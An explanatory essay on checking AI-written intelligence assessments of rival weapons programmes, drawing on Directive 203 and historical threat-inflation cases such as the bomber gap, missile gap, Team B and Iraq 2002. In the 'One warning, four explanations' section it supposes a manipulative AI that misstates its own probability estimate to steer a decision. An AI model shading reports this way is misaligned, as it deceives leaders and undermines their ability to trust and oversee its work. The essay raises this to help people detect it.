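# How leaders can check AI-generated assessments of a rival's military programmes

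## How states assess a rival's weapons, and where AI comes in

A threat assessment is a judgement, written for decision-makers, of what a rival state can do or is building, and sometimes of what it intends. Intelligence agencies produce most of them. A president who reads that a rival will have fifty new missiles in two years may buy interceptors, open talks or plan a strike, but can almost never inspect the factory first. In *AI and Expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes leaders as delegating both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service.

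Agencies now in turn delegate part of that work to AI systems. Sometimes the system sorts or translates material for a human analyst, and sometimes it writes the report. The leader who receives the report must still judge whether its warning is sound and decide how to respond.

### What an assessment contains

An assessment of a weapons programme centres on a stage, a number and a date. The stage may be research, testing, production or deployment, and each leaves different traces. Research shows up in scientific papers, hiring and equipment purchases. Missile tests are hard to hide because radars and satellites detect launches. Production is harder to observe because it happens indoors. Weapons become easier to observe again when they are deployed to bases with launchers, crews and storage bunkers.

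Analysts usually calculate a rival's missile numbers. When they cannot count finished missiles, they estimate a rate of production and multiply it by time. A plant that makes two rocket motors a month from January 2027 will have made 48 by the end of 2028. That is enough for 48 missiles if each needs one motor, but only 24 if each needs two, so the estimate depends on what analysts assume about the design. The agency then states how confident it is in the result.

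Factories and test stands are evidence of a rival's capability, meaning what it is able to do. They are weaker evidence of its intention, meaning what it plans to do, which depends on a few people who may not have decided yet and can quickly change their minds. A government may build missiles to attack, to deter an attack or to trade away in negotiations, and the factory looks the same from above in each case.

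An estimate of a rival's military programme concerns the months or years ahead, so leaders have time to seek a second source or commission a competing study. A warning of imminent attack concerns hours or days and rests on signs such as troops leaving barracks or crews fuelling missiles. Many of the checks that work on an estimate are too slow for a warning.

### From raw report to the leader's desk

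Most of the evidence comes from imagery, intercepted signals, human sources and open material. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) handles imagery from satellites and aircraft. Frank Whitworth, then its director, described its mission to the Council on Foreign Relations as targeting, warning and safety of navigation. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other signals, and the CIA recruits people with access to secrets. Open material includes newspapers, company records, public tenders and commercial satellite pictures.

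Agencies have long moved this material through what they call the intelligence cycle. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) divides the cycle into collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. An invented case shows what can happen to a claim as it moves through these stages.

An engineer at a supplier tells a CIA officer that a plant in the rival's interior has begun "serial work" on motors for a new medium-range missile. The officer writes a raw report recording what the engineer said, that it came from a colleague at the plant, and how reliable the engineer has been before. Translators put the engineer's words into English while imagery specialists measure a new hall at the plant. Analysts compare the report with the pictures, an intercepted order for rocket propellant ingredients and a public tender for heavy railway wagons, and judge that production has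 begun. Other agencies argue over the wording, and editors cut it. The result is finished intelligence, a report that weighs evidence from several sources and reaches a judgement. The version the leader receives gives the engineer's account half a sentence, and may leave out the question of whether "serial work" meant mass production or a series of trial castings.

### How US agencies express doubt

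After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, the law required someone to be responsible for the objectivity and method of finished intelligence. The resulting rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, date from 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), defines terms of probability and requires analysts who use them to choose from one of two equivalent sets.

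| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands that leaders see most often are wide. "Likely" covers probabilities from 55 to 80 percent. The scale defines only what the words mean. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, determines whether events that analysts call "likely" happen 55 to 80 percent of the time.

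The directive distinguishes the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but low confidence in a claim that a missile test is very likely next month if the claim rests on one official's remarks. To keep readers from confusing the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

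A leader can also check an assessment against the directive's other standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception, and distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. They should say when an argument depends on an assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also weigh plausible alternatives, name signs that would change their minds, and state whether the judgement differs from earlier ones.

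In practice, analysts apply the directive more loosely. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief, an online national security magazine, recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The same writer takes "unlikely" to mean less than 30 percent of the time, although the official band runs to 45 percent. If someone who worked with the scale for years reads the word that way, a minister can hardly be expected to read it more accurately unless the assessment includes the numbers.

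### Where language models enter

A language model is an AI system that answers questions and writes documents. Developers train it on large amounts of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment and adjusting its internal settings to reduce the errors. They then train it to follow instructions. With access to databases and other software, it can work as an agent, carrying out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Intelligence agencies also use narrower AI, such as programs that pick out vehicles in satellite pictures.

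AI enters the intelligence cycle early. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, writes that it is suited to filtering large datasets and translating. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, an NSA programme identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can sort millions of intercepts and focus on the relevant ones. In the invented case, such software would determine whether any analyst saw the propellant order and how "serial work" was translated into English. The finished assessment would show no sign of an error at either step.

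AI is also used to combine sources. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) says its Maven Smart System analyses and fuses sensor data. The CIA's OSIRIS, which uses language models, summarises open material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. Grunspan and her co-authors, two of them serving CIA strategists when they wrote, envisage AI that would merge many sources and also "synthesize new data to fill gaps". That proposal is hard to reconcile with Directive 203, because data that a model generates to fill a gap is an assumption, and readers need to be able to recognise it as one.

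Later in the process, models also draft assessments. Pfaff worries that analysts may give these drafts too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that a model that suggests hypotheses shapes how an analyst frames the problem before the analyst has reached any conclusion. Directive 203 offers little help, because it was written for human analysts. It uses "moderate confidence" to mean an analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgement. When a model writes the phrase, it may reflect a real weighing of the sources or only the usual wording of such reports.

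Some systems already produce whole reports. Freedberg (2025) reported in June that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was putting a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on imagery intelligence produced without human involvement. The agency's director, Frank Whitworth, wanted military commanders, the Secretary of Defense and the President to know what they were looking at. The label identifies a product as machine-made but doesn't indicate how often such products are right.

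### What the CIA and the Pentagon have announced

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and security. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis also said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the previous year and planned to build AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. These would draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. A Politico story reposted by Simple News Channel (2026) described the effort as part of the CIA's work on the "plans, intentions and capabilities"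 of foreign nations.

It is unclear how much of that first report AI produced on its own. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) made the same claim in its headline. The host's own summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, called it "AI-assisted", which could mean much less. An attendee's blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), attributed it to the Directorate of Operations, the branch that runs human sources. If so, it may have been a raw report rather than finished analysis, though the post is weak evidence. None of these accounts gives the report's subject. The disclosure shows that the CIA has given AI some new role in writing reports, but not that AI has assessed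 a rival's weapons on its own.

Speakers at the same event disagreed, at least implicitly, with NGA's practice. Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued that analysts should be allowed to experiment widely with AI, but that its unrefined output should be kept from policymakers.

The Pentagon's plans put more weight on speed. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set up seven "pace-setting projects", two of them for intelligence. Open Arsenal is to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant is to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a description that does not make clear what the project involves. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at all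 classification levels. The memorandum also calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", a mismatch between what a system does and what its users want.

The 30-day rule makes it hard to judge a system by its record. An assessment of missiles due in 2028 cannot be checked until 2028, by which time the department will have replaced the model that wrote it many times. Models also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* reports that Anthropic said its model Claude did intelligence analysis directly for the department. In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to drop Claude after the company refused to lift limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

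Adoption has sped up since. The department announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), ordered agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing such systems. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reported that the NSA planned to begin a reorganisation in October that includes a mission centre for AI. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), the CIA's director promised "smart risks" and insisted that people would still decide what to do,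 but his assurance does not extend to the assessments on which they base those decisions.

Less is publicly known about how intelligence agencies outside the United States use AI. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024, according to Semafor. It is much harder to tell from public sources how far Chinese agencies rely on language models to assess American weapons.

### One warning, four explanations

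Suppose an AI system has written up the invented missile case, and the leader receives this:

> The rival has likely begun series production of a new medium-range missile and is likely to deploy 40 to 60 by the end of 2028. We have moderate confidence in this assessment. It rests on a human source with indirect access, imagery of a new production hall and one intercepted order, and it assumes one motor per missile. We would revise it if no motors left the plant by mid-2027.

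The text follows Directive 203 closely. It keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, states an assumption and names a sign that would change the judgement. Four quite different processes could have produced it.

The system may be honest and right, meaning that it reports its own best estimate and the estimate is correct. In this case, the plant is making two motors a month, as the system reports.

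An AI system's assessment may be honest but mistaken. For example, a translation may fail to show that an engineer meant trial castings, so the system's best estimate is wrong about a programme that is still in testing. The model may also make up an intercepted order and present it as fact, an error that engineers call hallucination.

A rival may have misled the AI system by planting evidence. A government that wants to look stronger might put up an empty hall, publish a tender, place an order over a line it knows is tapped, and let a rumour reach an engineer. The system could weigh this evidence fairly, report its conclusion honestly, and still be wrong. Deception needs separate treatment from errors such as mistranslation because a rival can study the checks a leader uses and adapt to them.

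The system may instead be manipulative, meaning that it shapes its reports to bring about a decision, regardless of the evidence. For example, its internal estimate might put the chance of production at 30 percent, which the directive would call "unlikely", but it might write "likely" because that word would get an interceptor programme approved. Even a later discovery of missiles at the plant would not prove that the system had been honest, because its warning could have been true by luck.

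## Threat inflation and four cases of it

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. The best-documented cases come from the United States, which has declassified many of its old estimates and held public inquiries into some of the failures. In all of these cases, people inflated the threat without help from AI.

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, studied the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He distinguishes inflation from ordinary conservatism, the habit of leaning towards the darker reading when evidence is ambiguous. For Kaufmann, a claim counts as inflated if it meets any of four conditions:

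- It goes beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible.
- It belongs to a run of worst-case claims on questions that have little to do with one another. Disinterested analysis is unlikely to come out at the dark end every time.
- Its authors apply a double standard to intelligence, one that favours the worst case.
- It rests on circular logic. Bush administration officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

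Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what a disinterested analysis would justify. Kaufmann's conditions are easier for a leader to use than this definition, because the leader can check the claims and evidence against them without knowing anyone's motives. Both definitions rely on a disinterested expert, who may be hard to find when the evidence is secret and every agency that has seen it has a budget to defend.

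An estimate can be wrong without being inflated. If the analysts in the invented missile case assumed the wrong number of motors per missile, they made an honest mistake, provided the assumption was reasonable and they stated it.

Planners also ask for worst-case estimates. In an estimate of Soviet forces for mid-1960, the CIA (1957) defined "gross capabilities" as the maximum scale of attack by the forces it expected to exist, before any losses in combat. It added that the Soviet Union could do more if it set a date for war well in advance and prepared for it. An air-defence commander who knows that such a figure is a maximum can use it, but it becomes threat inflation when someone drops the label and passes it on as a forecast.

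Leaders can also misuse a sound estimate. In an October 2002 estimate, analysts judged that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kaufmann documents that officials nevertheless told the public he would run almost any risk to do so. Anyone who could compare the estimate with the speeches would have caught this misuse, which no check on the analysts would have revealed.

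### The bomber gap, 1955 to 1957

In 1954 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, according to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the period. Heavy bombers mattered because smaller Soviet bombers could reach North America only on one-way missions. Within about two years the agencies were projecting some 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but their projections then began to fall. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, John Eisenhower compared the 1957 and 1958 national estimates of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for the White House staff of his father, President Dwight Eisenhower.

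| Year | Projected in 1957 | Projected in 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 90–150 | – |
| 1958 | 150–250 | 100–125 |
| 1959 | 250–450 | 100–150 |
| 1960 | 400–600 | 100–200 |
| 1961 | 400–600 | 150–250 |
| 1962 | 400–600 | 200–300 |

The Army and the Joint Staff thought the 1957 figures were too high, and the Navy favoured the bottom of the range. The Air Force held that the figures covered only bombers, so any tankers would be additional.

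Estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet began to climb after a 1955 air display in Moscow. Soviet pilots flew ten new Bison bombers past a reviewing stand, then flew the same aircraft past again in a different formation. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since no air force can fly its whole fleet on a given day, analysts allowed for aircraft on the ground and concluded that up to 40 might exist, when the Soviet Union had probably built only ten.

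An error in the count became a larger error in the forecast. As a rough illustration, if a factory had built 40 bombers in the 14 months after the type first appeared in May 1954, it would have been finishing nearly three a month. At that rate, the fleet would pass 200 by mid-1960. If the factory had built only 10, the fleet would reach about 50 by the same date. American analysts went further and assumed that output would accelerate, because they took the display as a sign of a crash programme.

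American analysts had few facts to check their calculations against and a settled view of what Soviet leaders must want. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes full agreement in Washington by mid-1946 that those leaders believed in a historically destined conflict with the West. The national estimate of March 1956, reprinted in the CIA history, was openly based on judgements about how Soviet leaders would see their own requirements. The drafters expected them to see a need to strike American nuclear forces, to rely mainly on aircraft to do it, and so to put a substantial effort into bombers. The drafters also warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which it had done by the late 1950s.

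The Air Force gained most from the higher figures because it wanted more B-52 bombers to "catch up". In 1956 it claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons.

The U-2, a CIA photographic aircraft that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956. *The CIA and the U-2 Program, 1954-1974* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1998), a CIA history written with full access to the agency's records, reports that the July missions photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. By November the CIA was issuing lower production figures based on the pictures. One popular account holds that the flights made the overestimate worse, because a pilot photographed 30 Bisons at a single airfield and analysts multiplied that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases. That account is also hard to reconcile with the projections in John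 Eisenhower's memorandum, which fell after the flights.

The estimates fell slowly, though. The CIA history dates the overestimates from 1955 to the end of 1957. Secrecy was partly to blame, because the CIA's security office let so few people see U-2 photographs that many of its own analysts worked without them. Expectation probably played a part too. In May 1957 the estimates staff considered an early revision, and the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* shows that they treated the count of observed deliveries as a minimum and noted inconclusive signs that Bison production was "at last increasing". Howard Stoertz, who joined that staff in 1956, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that the truth emerged when the expected bombers did not appear in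 units and did not seem to be leaving the factories.

The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears, another heavy bomber, in service. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap early on, and the photographs gave the White House grounds to reject Air Force requests for more B-52s. He could not explain this in public without revealing the U-2. Pedlow and Welzenbach recount that some members of Congress suspected the Air Force of inflating the old figures to get more funding, while others suspected the White House of ordering the new figures lowered to save money.

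### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American agencies at first expected the Soviet Union to have about ten prototype ICBMs by 1959. By the end of 1958, according to John Eisenhower's memorandum, they thought it could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, and possibly in 1961.

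After that the agencies could no longer agree. The 1960 figures below come from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later figures come from a revised national estimate that the State Department's Office of the Historian prints as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). All are counts of missiles on launchers or of launchers ready to fire.

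| Estimate | Made by | For mid- to late 1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | about 50 | about 250 |
| September 1961 | The other agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The 1960 numbers rested on very little evidence. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an essay by Bird and Bird that the CIA published with the declassified documents, mentions a few flight tests and some gross estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. The analysts knew this. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) wrote that its bomber estimates rested mainly on good information about production and units. Its missile estimates relied much more on "indirect evidence" and on insights into Soviet military thinking, and the trends were "at best only dimly seen".

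Soviet leaders supplied evidence of their own. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. According to an internal CIA history reprinted by Bird and Bird, the agency asked specialists in foreign broadcasts to analyse the Soviet claims, and two of its missile analysts then wrote a paper on the results. Their paper treated it as fact that mass production had begun, as had a January memorandum for the White House.

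The analysts wrongly inferred a deployed force from a successful test. They believed in a "relatively steady though deliberately paced program" of deployment, in the words of another document from the Office of the Historian. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely. The September 1961 estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a few and to press on with a smaller successor. Many American analysts then mistook early preparations for the next missiles as signs of a wide deployment of the first.

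Each service gave an estimate that suited its budget. The Air Force, which would receive most of the money for a response, gave the highest, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. Senator John F. Kennedy and other Democrats used leaked figures to accuse Eisenhower of neglecting defence. Khrushchev also gained, because belief in missiles he did not have strengthened his position in the dispute over Berlin.

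Eisenhower resisted the pressure for higher spending, but he could not prove his critics wrong. His doubts were reasonable but less persuasive than their figures. He halted U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because he feared the diplomatic consequences. The flights he did allow photographed the missile test centres but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might have based missiles. He had officials brief Kennedy in July 1960, but Kennedy kept campaigning on the missile gap.

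To settle the question, American intelligence had to show that missiles were absent from an enormous country, which required pictures of nearly all the likely sites. Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, succeeded on its fourteenth attempt in August 1960. That mission returned more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September analysts had used the photographs to rule out many suspected sites, and every agency but the Air Force agreed on an estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers.

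That was still too high. Later accounts put the Soviet ICBM force at four launchers, while the United States had several dozen. The lowest estimate of 1960, the Army and Navy's 50, was therefore more than ten times the true figure. A leader who averaged the agencies' estimates, or trusted the lowest, would still have greatly overestimated the Soviet force.

The CIA's middle estimate looks more like an honest mistake, made with little information, than threat inflation. Bird and Bird call the accepted estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", but they also list biased analysis among the causes and tie each service's figures to its share of the budget. The September 1961 photographs confirmed the agencies' estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Analysts who were exaggerating every figure would probably have got that one wrong too. The press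 figures are much harder to defend. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote of as many as 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963, more than twice the Air Force's own projection of the following year.

### Team B, 1976

By the mid-1970s critics were accusing the CIA, with some justification, of the opposite fault, underestimating Soviet forces. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that projections made in the 1960s tended to run low, especially for later years, because analysts had not seen how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, made the charge publicly in 1974. President Gerald Ford's intelligence advisory board then asked the CIA to let outsiders compete with its analysts using the same secret evidence. The agency's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush,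 agreed in May 1976.

Sixteen outside experts formed three panels, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy, and strategy and objectives. The strategy panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its members concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and thought the official estimates understated the threat from many Soviet weapons. They forecast that the Soviets would have built "perhaps 500" Backfire bombers by early 1984. They also wanted the Backfire classed as a long-range strategic bomber, whereas the CIA considered it a shorter-range aircraft.

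Team B's reasoning was weakest on anti-submarine warfare. American missile submarines are safe as long as nobody can find them, and navies find submarines mainly by sound. Team B saw signs of growing Soviet research into other methods, such as detecting the disturbance a submarine leaves in the water, but no deployed system. It found that absence hard to understand after so much effort, and suggested that the Soviet navy might have deployed something that American intelligence had missed. It argued similarly that Soviet missile defence technology was probably better than the CIA believed, because research had continued at its old pace after the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

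Both arguments rely on evidence of effort in place of evidence of results. Finding an anti-submarine system would have confirmed the danger, and finding none was taken as a sign that the system was well hidden. The political scientist Richard Betts later identified a different flaw in Team B's reading of Soviet intentions. Soviet military writing described how to seize the advantage if a nuclear war came, but this did not show that the political leadership wanted one. There was a good deal of evidence that the leadership would do almost anything to avoid one.

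Opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, had the most to gain from the findings. Someone leaked them soon after Jimmy Carter won the 1976 election, and they later helped to justify the Reagan-era arms build-up. The panel's membership made its conclusions easy to predict. Paul Warnke, who became Carter's arms-control director, complained that it consisted entirely of people who had made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm. Joshua Rovner, a scholar of intelligence, calls this indirect politicisation, because the administration didn't dictate the findings but gave the exercise to known critics of the estimates.

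The Soviet Union had 235 Backfire bombers in 1984, fewer than half the number Team B had predicted. It experimented with unusual ways of finding submarines, but no known system could have put American missile submarines at risk. Anne Cahn, a former arms-control official, examined Team B's specific claims about weapons and judged them all wrong. Raymond Garthoff reviewed the declassified record and found that whenever Team B's corrections were wrong, they made the threat look larger. Bush himself concluded that the process was open to manipulation.

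Pipes rejected this verdict, saying in 2003 that the panel had dealt with one problem, whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy, and that events had proved the panel right. The historian Derek Leebaert agrees, citing Russian sources, though he grants that the report contained mistakes. The two sides are largely talking about different things. Team B had an arguable case on Soviet doctrine, and it was right that earlier estimates of missile numbers had been too low, but neither point supports the estimate of 500 Backfires. An agency that has guessed low in the past has reason to widen its range and look for the cause, but it cannot infer from the old error what a particular factory is making. Team B's corrections also went in one direction across bombers, missile defence, submarines and civil defence, which closely fits Kaufmann's second condition.

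### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American agencies completed a national estimate on Iraq after about three weeks' work. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including at least 100 and possibly 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme.

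The nuclear judgement relied heavily on aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of them, made to high specifications, and officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan in 2001. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the form used in bombs. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. Their dimensions matched those of tubes that Iraq already used for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The CIA inferred what Iraq wanted the tubes for from what someone could, with effort, make out of them.

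Much of the biological case rested on one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany and described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. German intelligence questioned him and sent Washington nearly 100 reports, but kept the Americans away from him. The number of reports made the evidence seem extensive, although every one depended on his honesty. One of the few sources who seemed to back him up was a defector whom the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already marked as a fabricator. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

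Analysts linked the pieces with a broader assumption that Iraq still had weapons and was hiding them. They took this for granted because Iraq had deceived United Nations inspectors in the 1990s and the inspectors had left in 1998. They expected Iraq to hide its weapons, so a lack of evidence did not surprise them.

The higher estimate suited an administration that already wanted to remove Saddam. Kaufmann argues that senior officials had been set on regime change since early 2001 and selected intelligence for its political usefulness. He quotes Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one issue "everyone could agree on". Kaufmann also argues that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies.

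Official inquiries contradict him on that last point. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements were overstated or were not supported by the underlying reports. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached a similar conclusion in 2005, and found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. A 2008 Senate report compared officials' speeches with the intelligence and found that many of their statements about weapons matched what the agencies believed, but those about a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda did not. Analysts therefore overstated their evidence on the weapons, while officials claimed more than the analysts had about Saddam's intentions and his links to terrorists.

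Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that it found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably for rockets. The United States invaded that month anyway. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found no mobile germ laboratories, but it did find chemical shells from before 1991 and work on missiles that exceeded the range the United Nations allowed.

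### The faulty inferences that recur

**Extrapolating from one sighting.** The Bison display is the plainest example, and Iraq is a less obvious one. In 2002 American satellites photographed suspected chemical sites more often than before. Analysts saw more truck movements in the pictures and inferred that Iraq had stepped up its activity. The Silberman–Robb commission found that at least part of the apparent increase came from the extra photography. A leader can ask how many separate observations a figure is based on, what the analysts multiplied them by, and whether surveillance had increased.

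**Reading missing evidence as concealment.** Rivals do hide things, so missing evidence sometimes does mean concealment, but the inference weakens as the search becomes more thorough. In 1959 Air Force officers could fairly argue that Soviet missiles might be in places no U-2 had flown over. By September 1961, according to the revised estimate published by the Office of the Historian, the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where deployment was most likely. That made the argument much weaker, although the Air Force still estimated the Soviet force at two to five times the other agencies' figure. Team B never named a search that would have changed its mind about Soviet submarines.

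**Filling a gap with what the rival ought to want.** The same September 1961 estimate cut the current figure but retained the judgement that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers. The Soviet Union did build them later in the decade. An inference from a rival's presumed wishes can give the right direction for a programme without giving a useful date, which a leader needs when deciding what to buy this year.

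One form of threat inflation is **treating an ability as a programme**. A factory that could make missiles, or a tube that could become a rotor, shows only that the rival has overcome one obstacle. The rival still has to decide to start a programme, pay for it and make it work.

**Later versions of an assessment can omit earlier doubts.** In its papers, the CIA first treated Khrushchev's claim of mass production as a boast to examine and later as an accepted fact. When the agencies published a public version of the Iraq estimate in October 2002, they removed most of the phrases, such as "we judge", that had introduced many of the conclusions in the classified text. They also did not say which agencies disagreed about the tubes.

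## Missed threats, and how much a warning proves

American agencies have also underrated real weapons programmes, some of them very large. A leader would therefore be wrong to discount every warning of a new weapon because of the bomber gap, the missile gap, Team B and the 2002 Iraq estimate.

### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), analysts had started in 1946 with a range of 1950 to 1953. As they studied the question, they narrowed their estimate towards the later date, which made it less accurate.

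The analysts based the date mainly on uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain were buying up supplies elsewhere. The analysts took their timetable from the American wartime project, without allowing for Soviet spying or the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be made to work.

They also had evidence to the contrary. In late 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Chemists can use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported the figures.

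In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They set the inference aside because a project of that size would need more ore than they believed the Soviet Union had. But Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed. A month after the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained that the estimates had rested entirely on "geologic reasoning".

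### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

After the supposed missile gap was disproved in 1961, American agencies went from overestimating long-term Soviet ICBM numbers to underestimating them. Their counts of missiles already in place were good, and so were their forecasts for the next year or two, but their longer forecasts, which Garthoff compares with the later counts, were far too low.

| Year of estimate | ICBM launchers projected | Actual number |
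|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

In 1964 even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figure, expected no more than 900 by mid-1970.

The analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred well-protected ones would be sufficient. But the United States had the same aim and had already decided to build more than 1,000. Analysts had overestimated the Soviet bomber force in the 1950s by guessing at what Soviet leaders ought to want, and the same approach now led them to underestimate the missile force.

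In 1974, Albert Wohlstetter accused the agencies of underestimating Soviet forces. He compared 51 forecasts from the defence secretaries' annual reports to Congress with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The top of the forecast range reached the actual number in only nine cases. This is strong evidence about the years he studied, but the comparison starts in 1962, just after the agencies had abandoned their worst overestimates.

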